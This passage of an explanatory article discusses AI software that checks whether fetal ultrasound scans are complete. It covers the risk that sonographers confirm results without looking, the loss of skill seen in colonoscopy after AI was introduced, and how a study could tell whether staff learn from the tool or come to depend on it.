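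It is much easier to tell whether a cerebellum is visible than to judge how suspicious a breast lesion looks, so a sonographer who examines the image should notice most of BioticsAI's errors. But with dozens of items on the list and other patients waiting, a sonographer may confirm all the green items at once without looking at the images. Clinics could limit this risk by requiring users to open the image behind each heart view before they confirm the results.

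Loss of skill takes longer to appear. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where, as in ultrasound, the operator has to steer an instrument and search at the same time. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. This was another before-and-after comparison, and the patients or the workload may have changed too. But the doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within months.

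With a completeness check, sonographers could lose a different skill, the habit of keeping track of which views are still missing. A clinic would notice the loss when the network failed, or when a sonographer moved to another manufacturer's machine, with which the software does not work. Sonographers would still get practice at obtaining views, because BioticsAI's software leaves them to find every view by hand. Van Nisselrooij and colleagues found that sonographers who performed more anomaly scans per year obtained better heart images, while years of experience made no measurable difference. An extra 100 scans a year went with a gain of about 0.6 points on the 20-point scale. This suggests that the ability to obtain a difficult view depends on regular practice.

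The opposite effect is also possible, since sonographers might learn from a prompt after every examination to save the views they tend to forget. Bustami complains in Palmer-Derrien's article that people who perform these scans get no continuous feedback on their work. Even the Dutch system, which is among the stricter ones, assesses only three scans per sonographer every two years, and about a quarter of the normal scans it assessed in one region lacked a heart view.

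The centre that tested BrightHeart's software could find out which effect is stronger by adding a fourth phase, in which sonographers who have used the tool for a year scan without it. The sonographers would have learned from the prompts if completeness stayed near 91%, and come to depend on the software if it fell below the original 59.5%.
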